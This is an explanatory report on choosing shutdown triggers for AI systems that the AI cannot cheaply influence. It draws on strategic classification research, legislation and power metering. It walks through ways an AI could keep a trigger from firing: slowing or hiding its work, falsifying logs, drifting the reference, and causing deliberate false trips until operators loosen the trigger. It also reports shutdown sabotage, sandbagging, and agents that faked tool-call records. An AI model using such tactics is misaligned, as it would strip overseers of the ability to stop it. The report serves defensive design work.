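# Choosing shutdown triggers that an AI system cannot cheaply influence

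## What a shutdown trigger reads, and why the AI's influence on it matters

A shutdown trigger is a rule that automatically stops an AI system when a measured quantity crosses a set line. Industrial plants have long relied on similar rules. A steam boiler, for example, has a pressure switch that shuts off the fuel when the pressure gets too high. The idea is newer for AI. Much of what companies and politicians call a "kill switch" is only the last part of a trigger. It can stop the system, but a person has to decide to use it. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells a product called Agent Kill Switch, which blocks the credentials an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks through software tools with little supervision) needs for its work. A human operator still gives the order, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. A trigger replaces that order with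 a measurement, so if the AI can change the measurement, the trigger may never fire.

The argument for automatic stopping rests mostly on speed and attention. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines, points out that a stop delayed by seconds may come after the harm. People also lose vigilance when they watch a process that almost never needs them. Perez had two language models code about 1,400 recorded incidents of AI harm. No stop occurred in about 80% of the 1,213 incidents that remained in the analysis. Where a stop was possible but absent, incidents with physical harm or with agents mostly lacked the technical means of stopping, while other incidents mostly lacked anyone with clear authority to act.

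### The parts of a trigger

A shutdown trigger has a quantity to measure (the trigger variable), a sensor that measures it, a path that carries the reading to the point of decision, a threshold, and a device that stops the AI system. The trigger trips when the reading crosses the threshold. In a data centre, the trigger variable might be the power that a row of machines draws. A meter on the supply cable measures the power, a wire carries the reading to a relay, and a circuit breaker cuts the supply if the reading passes a limit in kilowatts. The governed system is the AI system that the trigger is meant to stop, including all its running copies.

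OpenAI already runs a very different kind of trigger for developers who build on its models, described in its documentation, *Misalignment monitoring*. The variable is a judgement on whether an agent is following its user's instructions in consequential matters such as moving sensitive data. The sensor is a monitoring system that reviews the agent's reasoning and actions, and the stopping device is a block on the conversation. The agent keeps working during the review, so it may complete an action before the block comes, and the block does not undo that action. The alert that developers receive can show that the system registered a block, but OpenAI warns that this does not confirm that execution stopped. Some kinds of request produce an alert with no automatic stop, and requests through one of the company's interfaces get no such monitoring at all.

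An intruder could feed the sensor false data, cut the signal path, edit the threshold or disable the breaker. Ordinary security engineering can address all of these by keeping the equipment where the governed system has no access. The measured quantity is harder to protect because the governed system's own activity produces it. For example, a computer can lower the reading on a power meter by drawing less power, even if the meter itself is secure.

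### False trips and missed trips

A trigger can go wrong in two ways. A false trip fires on harmless activity, and a missed trip fails to fire on dangerous activity. If *x* is the reading and *t* the threshold, and the trigger trips whenever *x* is at least *t*, then:

- false-trip rate = P(*x* ≥ *t* | the activity is harmless)
- missed-trip rate = P(*x* < *t* | the activity is dangerous)

Raising *t* lowers the false-trip rate but raises the missed-trip rate. To lower both, the designer needs a variable whose readings differ more between harmless and dangerous activity. How much they differ is the variable's relevance, which describes how well the variable works when nobody is manipulating it.

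Failing to stop a machine and stopping it needlessly can both cause serious harm, even with machines far simpler than AI systems. Perez describes a man who fell at the foot of an escalator near Boston in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the stop button, and he died ten days later. But pressing the button needlessly can injure people on the escalator, and an abrupt halt in a chemical plant can cause the release it was meant to prevent.

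A false trip that shuts down an AI system takes away a service people may depend on. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* raises the disruption of critical services as an objection to shutting models down. A shutdown can also affect far more people than its cause requires. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models. Perez recounts that the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. People made that decision, but an automatic trigger that could only withdraw a model from everyone would have the same effect each time it tripped by mistake.

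Monitoring can fail to trip when it should. Anthropic staged 40 simulated attacks to test the automated monitoring described in its risk report on the model Claude Opus 4.6. Axios reports that 20 of the attacks escaped detection in all ten trials, and that the monitoring caught only 8 every time. OpenAI gives no error rates for its own monitoring service, but says it "can miss issues or flag legitimate activity".

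### Six candidate variables

Designers have roughly six kinds of reading to choose from:

- Metered power is the electricity that the machines draw, read by a meter on the supply line outside them.
- Egress is the data that leaves a defined network boundary, which a device at the boundary can count.
- Hardware counters are tallies that chips keep of their own work, such as how busy their processing units are.
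- Logs are the records that software writes about what ran, which tools an agent called and which requests the system refused.
- Self-reports are the AI's own statements about what it is doing and why.
- Behaviour scores are ratings that a separate monitor, often another AI model, gives to the AI's actions or reasoning.

Hardware counters and logs are both telemetry, the readings a machine's own sensors and software report about it. Practitioners often start with telemetry, or at the network boundary, because the equipment is familiar. Jim Sherlock, who runs AI and cybersecurity research at the security company ProCircular, told IT Brew that he likes to route agents' calls through a gateway and watch for sudden spikes in call rates, large and unusual data pulls, or repeated permission denials.

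Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, group the options for halting dangerous AI work by where the monitoring happens. A government could monitor the data centre from outside the chips, build mechanisms into the hardware, or run monitoring software on the machines. They rate the technology for data-centre controls as ready and the other two as far from ready, and they add that software "may be easier to subvert than other methods". They are concerned with companies or states that break the rules, but the same ordering is at least plausible when the AI itself is the adversary, since an AI agent works in software and does not handle physical equipment.

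### Why an AI system differs from a boiler

Installing a shutdown switch does not change the steam pressure in a boiler. Perez contrasts capable AI agents with trains and chemical reactions: only momentum keeps a train from stopping, and only thermodynamics keeps a reaction going, but a capable AI agent can model the mechanism that would halt it and act to defeat it. It can also corrupt the evidence used to decide whether to stop it.

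The missed-trip rate depends on how likely a low reading is when the danger is real. For a boiler, physics determines that likelihood, so an engineer can measure it once and rely on the result. For an AI system, the likelihood depends partly on how the system influences the reading. If the AI is unaware of the trigger or indifferent to it during a test, the measured missed-trip rate may therefore be much too low.

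This can happen without the system or anyone else planning it. Suppose a trigger cuts off training runs whenever a reading goes high, and runs that finish earn more reward. Training will then favour whatever behaviour keeps the reading low. According to Perez's summary of their work, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showed in 2016 that a system that learns from reward can learn from repeated interruptions either to avoid them or to seek them out. A more capable agent could work out how to influence the trigger from documentation it finds on the network or from seeing which activities end in a stop. Keeping the trigger's variable secret helps less if many copies are running and can communicate, because when one copy trips the trigger, the others can learn from it.

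Experiments support parts of this. Perez cites Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models and found that some sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even under explicit instructions to allow shutdown. Those models interfered with the mechanism itself. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities, is closer to the subject of this section because it lowers the score that would lead to the model being restricted. Something similar has happened outside planned experiments. According to Casar (2026), a House Democrat who wrote to OpenAI about the breach, the company's agents broke out of a security test in July 2026 and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, where they faked records of their tool calls and tried to alter transcript logs.

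Some evidence points the other way. The shutdown experiments use contrived dilemmas, and the models often suspect they are being tested. In a benchmark of realistic and harmless scenarios that Perez cites, resistance to shutdown appeared in about 16% of cases, among the lowest rates for any misaligned motive. More often, agents drifted, taking one sensible-looking step after another until they had done something they should not have. Drifting agents are much easier to catch. In one study, a simple monitor flagged 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened.

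The choice of variable depends largely on which kind of failure the designer has in mind. Against drift, relevance is nearly all that matters. Against a system that works to stay under the threshold, the designer also needs a variable that is hard to manipulate, meaning that the AI would have to give up or risk a lot to keep the reading safe while still doing the dangerous thing. A relevant variable can still be easy to manipulate. Since nobody can promise in advance that a capable system will only drift, a trigger for severe cases has to allow for one that tries to evade it.

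### Influence by the AI, by its operator and by outsiders

The operator, the organisation that runs the hardware and software on which the governed system works, may also want to change a reading, to avoid an interruption to its business. In the standard example, Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to cheat on emissions tests. Perez uses the case to mark the boundary between deception by people and deception by the system itself, since managers and engineers devised the scheme. A sensor that the operator owns may protect well against the AI but not at all against the operator. Protection against the operator requires a device that belongs to a verifier, someone who need not trust either the operator or the AI.

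Outsiders can influence a shutdown trigger. An attacker who is misusing an AI system would want to keep the trigger from firing, while a competitor or a vandal might want to set it off. In one case Perez reports, a stranger changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner and gave it instructions. The agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges. A stopping mechanism that accepts commands or messages without checking who sent them gives any outsider a way to cause a false trip.

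The set of logs and sensors that an AI can influence can change. A language model only produces output, and a surrounding program turns that output into actions, using the permissions the operator has granted. The AI's influence on a log or sensor therefore depends heavily on those permissions. If an agent gets hold of an administrator's credentials, it gains much of the operator's influence and may be able to affect a sensor that previously seemed out of its reach.

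### OpenAI's letter to Congress

These questions became practical in the summer of 2026. After the July breach, Casar and another House Democrat, Doris Matsui, asked OpenAI about its safeguards. The company answered that its engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities", according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026). It also promised to monitor more closely the tools its systems use and the steps they follow, but it did not supply the log of the hack. Casar dates the letter 31 August, while The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026), citing his office, dates it 2 September.

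OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026) describes monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, and page researchers and security engineers when the model does something misaligned or dangerous. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. OpenAI's end goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

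The present arrangement already has most of the parts of a shutdown trigger. A monitor pages people based on a behaviour score, and they decide whether to stop the system. They can catch a false alarm before it stops anything, but they can do much less about a problem the monitor misses, because they look only when paged. Removing them would save up to half an hour, but the outcome would then depend on the score alone.

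### The AI Kill Switch Act

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (Lieu, 2026), which would require large developers to maintain the ability to stop a model from running, cut off users, and shut the system down. The Act would apply to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million. After a "covered incident", the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use that ability, and a company that defied the order would risk a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

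Four kinds of event count as covered incidents, provided that they happen outside adversarial or other structured testing:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
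- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by altering its safety restrictions or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

Lieu specifies no quantity, sensor or threshold for detecting any of these. The figures in the text concern the size of the company, the cost of the computing and the harm done. The text mentions telemetry twice, as something to preserve after a shutdown order and as a way to check that the company obeyed. The closest it comes to a trigger is a passage on graduated measures, from slowing a system down to shutting it off, which would apply on "evidence of a credible risk" of a covered incident. It does not define that evidence or require a stop to be automatic.

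An engineer also could not wire the four events directly to a circuit breaker. Deaths and damages can be counted only after the harm is done. Concealment is a worse trigger variable, because the monitor's reading stays normal when a system successfully conceals its actions. The trigger has to use another quantity in its place that changes when the hidden activity occurs.

Leaving the trigger variable out of the bill has some merit, because a variable written into a statute would be public, hard to change, and known to any AI system that had read the law. The bill requires the Secretary to publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down, due within 180 days of enactment, and those might be more specific. But the same gap appears elsewhere in the law. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. The European Union's AI Act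 requires makers of high-risk systems to build in a way of interrupting them, but doesn't specify what evidence a suspension should be based on.

In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted it passed before the new Congress sits in January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026), which also reported doubt about whether the bill would cover an incident that, like July's, began in internal testing. A Senate counterpart from the Republican John Kennedy, the AI Emergency Button Act, would let the companies decide whether to activate the switch. It failed to get fast-track approval on 16 September after Senator Rand Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill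 amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). As of 4 December, Congress had no consensus on which proposals might make it into a final law, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). For now, the companies that build the systems choose what a shutdown trigger measures.

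## Estimating what it would cost the AI to move a reading

Manipulation cost is what the AI must give up or risk to keep a reading on the safe side while still doing the dangerous thing. A company can estimate it, at least roughly, before installing a trigger. Each estimate must be for a particular danger, because the manipulation cost of the same variable can be high for one danger and zero for another. A secret training run that lasts for weeks needs a great deal of electricity, so hiding it from a power meter means giving up much of the computing. Sending a stolen password to an outsider takes almost no electricity, so the meter would show a normal reading without any effort by the AI, and the manipulation cost is zero.

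### Describing the danger and the AI's access

To estimate how hard it would be for the AI to move a reading, the designer needs to name a specific danger, such as "copying the model's weights to a computer outside the company", rather than "misbehaviour". The designer should also write down the smallest version of that danger that would still do serious harm, since an AI can often lower a reading by doing less, or by doing the same thing more slowly.

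The next thing to estimate is the time between the first sign of danger and irreversible harm, because detecting the danger, deciding to act and stopping the system must all happen within it. OpenAI's staff have 30 minutes to review a severe alert. That is a small part of a training run that takes weeks, but an agent could copy a file of passwords in a few seconds. The time available also determines how useful a delay is. If manipulating the reading stretches a one-day theft to three months, people have three months to discover it by other means.

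The designer then lists everything the governed system can read, write to or persuade. It may be able to read the trigger's documentation, the live value of the reading, or the record of past trips. It may be able to write to logs and configuration files, or start work on other machines. It could perhaps persuade the engineers who maintain the trigger, or other AI models, such as a monitor that scores its behaviour. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override, draws on earlier formal work to argue that an agent has an incentive to modify human enforcement when that enforcement keeps it from its goal. The list should also include access that the AI could gain in a step or two, for example by finding an administrator's password in a shared folder.

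### Three routes to a safe reading

An AI can keep a reading safe during dangerous activity by changing the activity, the reading or the reference.

Changing the activity means doing the dangerous thing in a way that has less effect on the measured quantity. The sensor's reading remains accurate. The system might slow down, spread the work over more machines, or switch to a method the sensor does not cover. This can happen without the system planning it. Liu and Xia (2026), in *Monitoring One Channel Is Not Communication Control*, trained pairs of simple agents to communicate over two channels, then monitored one channel much more heavily than the other. The agents moved most of their messages to the less-watched channel, although it was less reliable and cost more to use, and still got about 91% of their answers right.

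Changing the reading means falsifying the value at the sensor or anywhere between the sensor and the decision. An agent with the right permissions could edit a log in seconds. To falsify a meter reading on a supply cable, it would need a person to touch the equipment, or access to the software that handles the meter's data.

The designer sets the threshold from a reference, which is a set of recordings of permitted activity. An AI that influences those recordings can change what counts as normal. Suppose an operator updates the threshold every month from the previous month's power use. If the AI's ordinary work gradually becomes more wasteful, the threshold rises with it, and eventually a dangerous workload can run without exceeding it. The AI might also persuade an engineer that the threshold is too strict. Using only recordings from before the AI had any access prevents most of this. But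 legitimate work changes over time, so an old reference causes more and more false trips, which puts pressure on the operator to update it.

The AI can choose among the three routes, so a variable's manipulation cost is no higher than that of the least costly route. It may be lower if the AI can combine routes. A tamper-proof meter adds little protection if the AI can edit the file that contains the threshold.

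### Putting a price on each route

The price of a route has three parts. Lost output is the dangerous work that the AI fails to do, or does later. Effort is the time, computing and access that the manipulation itself uses up. The last part is the risk that somebody discovers the manipulation. Roughly:

manipulation cost = lost output + effort + (probability of discovery × loss if discovered)

An AI benefits from manipulating a reading when the gain exceeds the cost of moving it. The gain is how much better the AI would do at whatever it is pursuing by carrying on undetected than by taking its best option without manipulation.

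Suppose a forbidden training run takes 10 days at full power, and a trigger trips at anything above half power. If speed falls in proportion to power, the AI can avoid the trigger by running at half power for 20 days. If inspectors have a 5% chance of finding the run each day, the delay raises their chance of finding it before it finishes from 40% to 64%. These numbers are illustrative, but researchers have measured the overhead of disguising real workloads.

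What an AI must use or give up to move a reading is measured in different units, and nobody can be sure what the AI would gain when its goals are uncertain. A designer can avoid much of this difficulty by considering the harm instead of the AI's preferences. If the easiest manipulation leaves the AI too slow to do serious harm before somebody finds the manipulation, the trigger has worked, whether or not the AI thinks the attempt worthwhile. A burden that would deter a human thief, such as waiting a year, might not deter an AI. A designer should therefore count a delay as protection only if somebody is likely to use the extra time to look for manipulation.

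### Why the AI must be able to affect the reading

It is tempting to look for a variable that the AI cannot affect at all. There are plenty of them, such as the date or the outdoor temperature. But they say nothing about what the AI is doing. If the AI's activity has no effect on the reading *x*, then in any given circumstances *x* is equally likely to cross the threshold *t* whether the activity is dangerous or harmless:

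P(*x* ≥ *t* | dangerous) = P(*x* ≥ *t* | harmless)

The right-hand side is the false-trip rate, and the left-hand side is one minus the missed-trip rate. The two error rates therefore add up to one, as they would for a trigger that tripped at random. A timer that shuts a system down every night may be a sensible precaution, but it is as likely to stop a harmless system as a dangerous one.

Events outside the AI's control can be good reasons to stop it. If another company's copy of the same model has just attacked a hospital, an operator might well want to shut its own copy down. But that attack is evidence about the model in general, so the operator can't tell from it whether its own copy is attacking something now or sorting invoices. A reading can only help with that if it depends on what the AI does, as even the reading on a tamper-proof power meter does.

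The designer wants a variable for which a safe reading is hard to produce during dangerous activity and easy to produce the rest of the time. The trigger will miss dangerous systems if every system can easily produce a safe reading, and it will slow down or stop useful work if none can. The economist Michael Spence made a related point about job markets in 1973, when he argued that a qualification is informative to employers if it is easier to get for the people they want to hire. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) extend the point to automated decisions in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*. They argue that a feature people can manipulate can be worth using if the people a rule should accept can change it and the people it should reject cannot.

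### Strategic classification

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, turned this problem into a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule *f* that gives each case a score of +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). Contestant starts with features *x*, sees the rule, and can change the features to *y* at a cost *c*(*x*, *y*). Contestant's payoff is:

*f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*)

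Going from rejection to acceptance raises the first term by 2, so Contestant changes its features only if doing so costs less than 2. Jury does well if its rule, applied to the changed features, gives the right answer about the original ones. For a shutdown trigger, Jury is the designer, Contestant is the AI, and acceptance means the trigger does not trip.

The number of books in a child's home is a good predictor of success at school. But Hardt and colleagues point out that if schools used it to select pupils, parents could fill an attic with unread books. A school that knows the price of books can allow for this. Suppose it wants children from homes with more than 50 books, each book costs 0.02 units, and admission is worth 2 units to parents. They will buy up to 99 books, since 100 would cost as much as admission is worth. The school can therefore set the bar at 150 books. A family with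 51 will buy the 99 it needs, but a family with 50 would need 100 and won't buy them.

This rule sorts the children perfectly, but it makes many qualified families buy books they don't want. The equivalent for a shutdown trigger is a stricter threshold that allows for the expected manipulation. Harmless work then takes extra effort because it has to stay under that threshold. A strict threshold can compensate for a variable that is easy to manipulate, but harmless work avoids the extra effort if the variable is hard to manipulate only during dangerous activity.

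Book-buying has what Hardt and colleagues call a separable cost, *c*(*x*, *y*) = max{0, *c*₂(*y*) − *c*₁(*x*)}, where *c*₁ depends only on the starting point and *c*₂ only on the end point. For separable costs, they found efficient algorithms that learn nearly optimal rules. Their method also covers the minimum of several separable costs, which resembles an AI choosing the lowest-cost route of several, though the computing time can grow exponentially with the number of routes. For costs in general, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient algorithm can do it unless P = NP.

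The researchers tested the approach on spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. A spammer can easily reword a message, but removing a link to malware defeats the message's purpose. The rule that allowed for gaming beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and the researchers had poorly modelled how hard each change was for spammers. The link is close to an ideal trigger variable because the spammer can get a safe reading only by removing what makes the message dangerous.

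The theory is harder to apply when the designer does not know the costs. *Strategic Classification With Externalities* (2024) notes that the standard literature assumes the designer knows them. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) drops that assumption and has the designer publish a series of rules and learn from how people respond to each. When the danger is severe, the designer cannot risk learning from rounds in which the AI defeats the trigger, and would have to learn from rehearsals with harmless tasks instead.

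People can also respond to a rule by improving. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models people as choosing between manipulation and improvement based on the relative cost and effectiveness of each. In this model, when improvement is very costly, everyone who responds to the rule manipulates. For an AI agent, improvement might mean dropping a forbidden step or asking permission for an unusual one. If approval is quick, an agent that legitimately needs to move a lot of data has less reason to disguise the transfer.

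### Measuring manipulation costs in Kenya

In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) measured manipulation costs in a field experiment instead of assuming them. In Kenya, 1,557 people installed an app that recorded over a thousand features of their phone use. Digital lenders use similar data to decide how much to lend, and some borrowers have learned to game those decisions.

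In some weeks the participants received a flat payment, and the app recorded their natural behaviour. In other weeks each participant received a randomly chosen offer tied to one behaviour, such as 12 shillings for every incoming call. Because the offers were random, the researchers could measure how much each behaviour changed in response to money.

They assumed that the cost of moving a behaviour from its natural level *x*₀ to *x* is ½*c*(*x* − *x*₀)², where *c* differs for each behaviour. Someone who earns *β* cents per action will then do *β*/*c* extra actions. The table gives some of their estimates of *c* and the number of extra actions a week that one cent per action would produce in this model.

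| Behaviour | *c* (US cents per action²) | Extra actions at 1 cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Text sent | 0.03 | about 30 |
| Call made | 0.48 | about 2 |
| Call received | 1.11 | about 0.9 |
| Different person who sends a text | 6.04 | about 0.2 |

Sending a text is easy and needs nobody's help, whereas receiving a call requires somebody else to make one. The direct measurements show similar differences, with the number of texts sent being 49 times more responsive to payment than the number of people called during working hours. Complicated measures, such as how much the number of texts varies from day to day, were harder to change than simple counts. People at the 90th percentile of ability found manipulation twice as easy as those at the 10th, so an estimate of how hard a reading is for one AI model to move may be wrong for another.

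In the last stage, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings for using their phones as, for example, a high earner would. An ordinary rule predicted each trait from natural behaviour. A robust rule also used the measured costs, and tended to give less weight to behaviours that were easy to manipulate. When participants could see the formula, the ordinary rule's error was 23% higher than when the formula was secret. With its formula also public, the robust rule's error was 9.3% above that baseline. These figures are averages over all the traits, and for income alone the difference between the two public rules was not statistically significant. The robust rule was slightly less accurate on natural behaviour, a small example of the trade-off between resistance to manipulation and relevance.

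Excluding the behaviours that are easiest to manipulate did worse in simulations because it discarded useful information. Repeatedly refitting the ordinary rule to recent behaviour could also fail. In one simulation, it alternated between two bad rules, each of which fitted the latest data well but failed when people responded to it. An operator who keeps updating a trigger's reference from the AI's recent activity could end up in a similar cycle.

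Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, including researchers in related fields, to predict how Kenyans would respond to the offers. The costs implied by their predictions had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs, so guessing was a weak substitute for measurement. The online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) shows how to estimate costs when people may already be gaming an existing rule, but the results then depend more heavily on the model's assumptions. This is a reason to record a shutdown trigger's reference before the AI has anything to gain by influencing it.

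A developer could run a similar experiment on an AI by giving it a harmless task that uses the same resources as the dangerous one, rewarding it for finishing with a low reading, and measuring how much output it loses as the reward increases. The main difficulty is that an AI that recognises the test might do better by hiding how easily it can manipulate the reading, whereas the Kenyan participants earned more by showing what they could do. The AI may therefore be able to lower the reading with less lost output than the test measures, and the next model may lose even less.

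### Where the incentive to manipulate comes from

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, offer a way to find incentives to manipulate without measuring anything. They use causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show how an agent's decision *D* affects other variables and finally its utility *U*, the quantity it tries to maximise. An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable *X* if influencing *X* is a means of changing its utility. To test for this, one imagines that *X* responds to some other decision *d* while everything else stays as it was. The incentive exists if, for some such *d*, this would change the expected utility under every optimal policy:

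E[*U* with *X* responding to *d*] ≠ E[*U*]

Everitt and colleagues proved that, in a diagram with one decision, such an incentive is possible if and only if a path of arrows leads from *D* through *X* to *U*. For a typical shutdown trigger, there is such a path:

decision → activity → reading → trip → shutdown → utility

A designer could remove the incentive and keep the reading informative by cutting the path between shutdown and utility. Cutting the path before the reading would also remove the incentive, but the reading would then carry no information about the activity. Everitt and colleagues describe a similar redesign for a system that recommends posts. If the system earns reward for clicks, it has an incentive to change users' opinions, perhaps by making them more emotional and so more predictable. If it instead earns reward for the clicks that a separate model predicts from users'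 original preferences, changing their opinions would no longer increase its reward.

*MONA* (2025) applies the same criterion to a training method that rewards an agent for the immediate result of each step and for an overseer's approval of that step. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent learns to maximise reward over time, so it has a control incentive on every later state and reward, whereas an agent trained with MONA has one only on the current state and its rewards. The training should therefore give the MONA agent no reason to prevent a trigger from tripping several steps later, although it still has an incentive to influence the overseer's approval.

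*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega et al., 2019) suggests using the diagrams to find the points that need extra protection. To choose a trigger, a designer can draw the causal path for each candidate variable and mark the arrows the AI can change. But the diagrams show only where an incentive can exist, not whether it is strong enough to outweigh the cost of moving the reading. The designer also has to know the causal links, and an AI may find one missing from the drawing. An agent with no incentive to control a reading may still change it as a side effect of its work.

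### Making the AI want to trip the trigger

An AI has reason to manipulate a reading only when it would gain more than it gives up, so a designer can try to reduce the gain. In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) proposes an extreme version of this, in which the AI's primary goal is to be shut down. Its useful work is a secondary goal, which it pursues if it cannot get itself shut down. Earlier papers had discussed AI that seeks its own shutdown, and Conitzer develops the idea into a kind of tripwire.

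The AI runs inside two nested sandboxes, which are restricted computing environments. The outer one is as strong as possible, while the inner one is deliberately weak so that any AI with worrying abilities can break out of it and reach a simple, reliable shutdown button. For example, the developers could set up a public website that shuts the AI down as soon as anyone visits it, and tell the AI about it. An AI that gained unrestricted access to the web, or learned to manipulate people into visiting pages for it, could then get itself shut down. An AI without such abilities would do best to continue its work.

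Conitzer gives an informal proof that this would prevent dangerous AI, under four assumptions:

- For every dangerous combination of abilities, some weaker combination is already enough to escape the inner sandbox.
- Developers test an AI with abilities between those two levels before they try a stronger one.
- That AI immediately escapes and presses the button.
- People then stop building stronger AI.

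If all four hold, AI development ends before anyone creates a dangerous system. Conitzer calls the assumptions "rather strong", and each could fail. The developers might fail to foresee a dangerous ability and so provide no exit for it. Abilities might jump from safe to dangerous between one model and the next. An AI trained to complete every objective might finish its other work before shutting down, and do a lot of damage in the meantime. Developers who want a working product might keep strengthening the inner sandbox.

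The proposal has practical problems too. The AI might spend its time trying to escape when it should be working, though Conitzer expects developers could make it give up after a short attempt. It would be worse if the AI worked well for years, until people depended on it, and then discovered how to shut itself down.

Much of this analysis depends on the assumption that the AI really wants to press the button. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) points out that an incentive has no effect unless it enters the agent's decision problem, however its designers describe it. A prompt that tells a language model to seek shutdown may not give it that goal, because training also shapes the model's behavior. If the model does adopt the goal, it has reason to set off the trigger rather than avoid it. The designer then has to make sure that an AI without dangerous abilities cannot easily set off the trigger,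 and no longer has to worry that the AI will hide a dangerous ability from it.

### Deliberate false trips

An AI that wants to keep running could also benefit from tripping the trigger. Each false trip interrupts the operator's business, and after enough of them the operator may raise the threshold or switch the trigger off. Conitzer worries that people would react similarly to his own design, restarting the AI after each shutdown and making the next shutdown a little harder, until the safeguard is pointless. An AI could deliberately provoke that reaction by repeatedly doing something harmless that it knows will trip the trigger.

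The AI's total loss from this tactic is the number of false trips it takes multiplied by the loss from each one. That total can be very small for a system with many copies. If the operator loses patience after 20 false trips, and each trip stops one of 1,000 copies for an hour, the AI loses 20 hours of one copy's work, which is the same as stopping all the copies for 72 seconds.

Stopping every copy at each trip would make the AI lose more each time, but it would also do more harm to users and might make the operator lose patience sooner. It is probably better to make the trigger hard to loosen. The operator could investigate each trip before restarting, and look for harmless activity that keeps crossing the threshold for no good reason. A verifier, rather than the staff who suffer the interruptions, could make the final decision on any change to the threshold.

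### A rating table for any variable

Before filling in the table, the designer should write down the variable, the owner of the sensor, the danger, the time available, and how much staying under the threshold would hinder harmless work. A route is cheap if the AI could use it with the access it already has while losing little of its dangerous output. It is expensive if using it would make the AI too slow to do serious harm in time, or would almost certainly get it caught. Anything in between is moderate. The variable gets the rating of its cheapest route, or a lower one if a combination of routes is cheaper.

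| | Change the activity | Change the reading | Change the reference or force false trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI would have to do | | | |
| Access it needs, and whether it has it | | | |
| Dangerous output lost or delayed | | | |
| Effort | | | |
| Risk of discovery, and by whom | | | |
| Basis for the estimate (measurement, test or guess) | | | |
| Price (cheap, moderate or expensive) | | | |

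## Metering electrical power from outside the machine

Every operation on a chip uses electricity, so a meter on the supply cable can measure a machine's work without relying on the machine's software. Power, radio emission, sound and heat are all side channels, which are physical traces of computation that can be measured from outside the chip. They appeal to designers of shutdown triggers because software alone cannot tamper with an external sensor, such as a meter clamped to a cable.

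### What a verifier's meter protects

A meter that belongs to the verifier prevents the AI from changing the reading itself, which is one of the AI's three ways to get a safe reading. The verifier owns the sensor, the wire and the computer that compares the reading with the threshold, and the signal never passes through anything that the AI or the operator controls. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes separate devices of this kind so that a verifier need not rely on security features inside the AI chips.

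The protection lasts only as long as nobody tampers with the meter. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), which considers a data centre whose owner may be cheating, recommends guards, tamper-evident parts and unannounced inspections for the verifier's own equipment. The meter also needs its own connection, because the AI could reach it through the data centre's ordinary network.

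The AI can still use the other two routes. It can change its activity so that dangerous work draws less power or draws it in a pattern that looks more innocent. It can also influence the reference. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) found that a monitor fitted to permitted work can fail without visible signs if forbidden training runs while the verifier is recording the reference. The AI can also easily cause false trips on purpose, because any pointless calculation raises the reading.

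### How much computation can hide under an energy reading

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how many undeclared operations (additions and multiplications) a graphics processing unit (GPU) could run without making its energy total suspicious. In their set-up, an operator declares how many operations the GPU carried out during some period, and any hidden operations run in that same period. The verifier trusts the power meter completely and accepts that the declared work ran.

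The power that a GPU draws at any moment is

*P* = *rF* + *P*₀

where *F* is the number of operations per second, *r* is the energy that each one costs, and *P*₀ is overhead such as leakage and cooling. If *r* and *P*₀ were fixed, the verifier could subtract the overhead, divide by *r* and know the answer. But *r* depends on the numeric format (how the chip represents each number), on the numbers themselves, on where in memory they are, and on the supply voltage. Circuits use energy when bits flip, so multiplying zeros costs less than multiplying varied numbers. On NVIDIA's A100, a common AI chip, the most expensive operations that Kimpson and colleagues measured used about 25 times as much energy as the cheapest. Most of that difference came from the numeric format.

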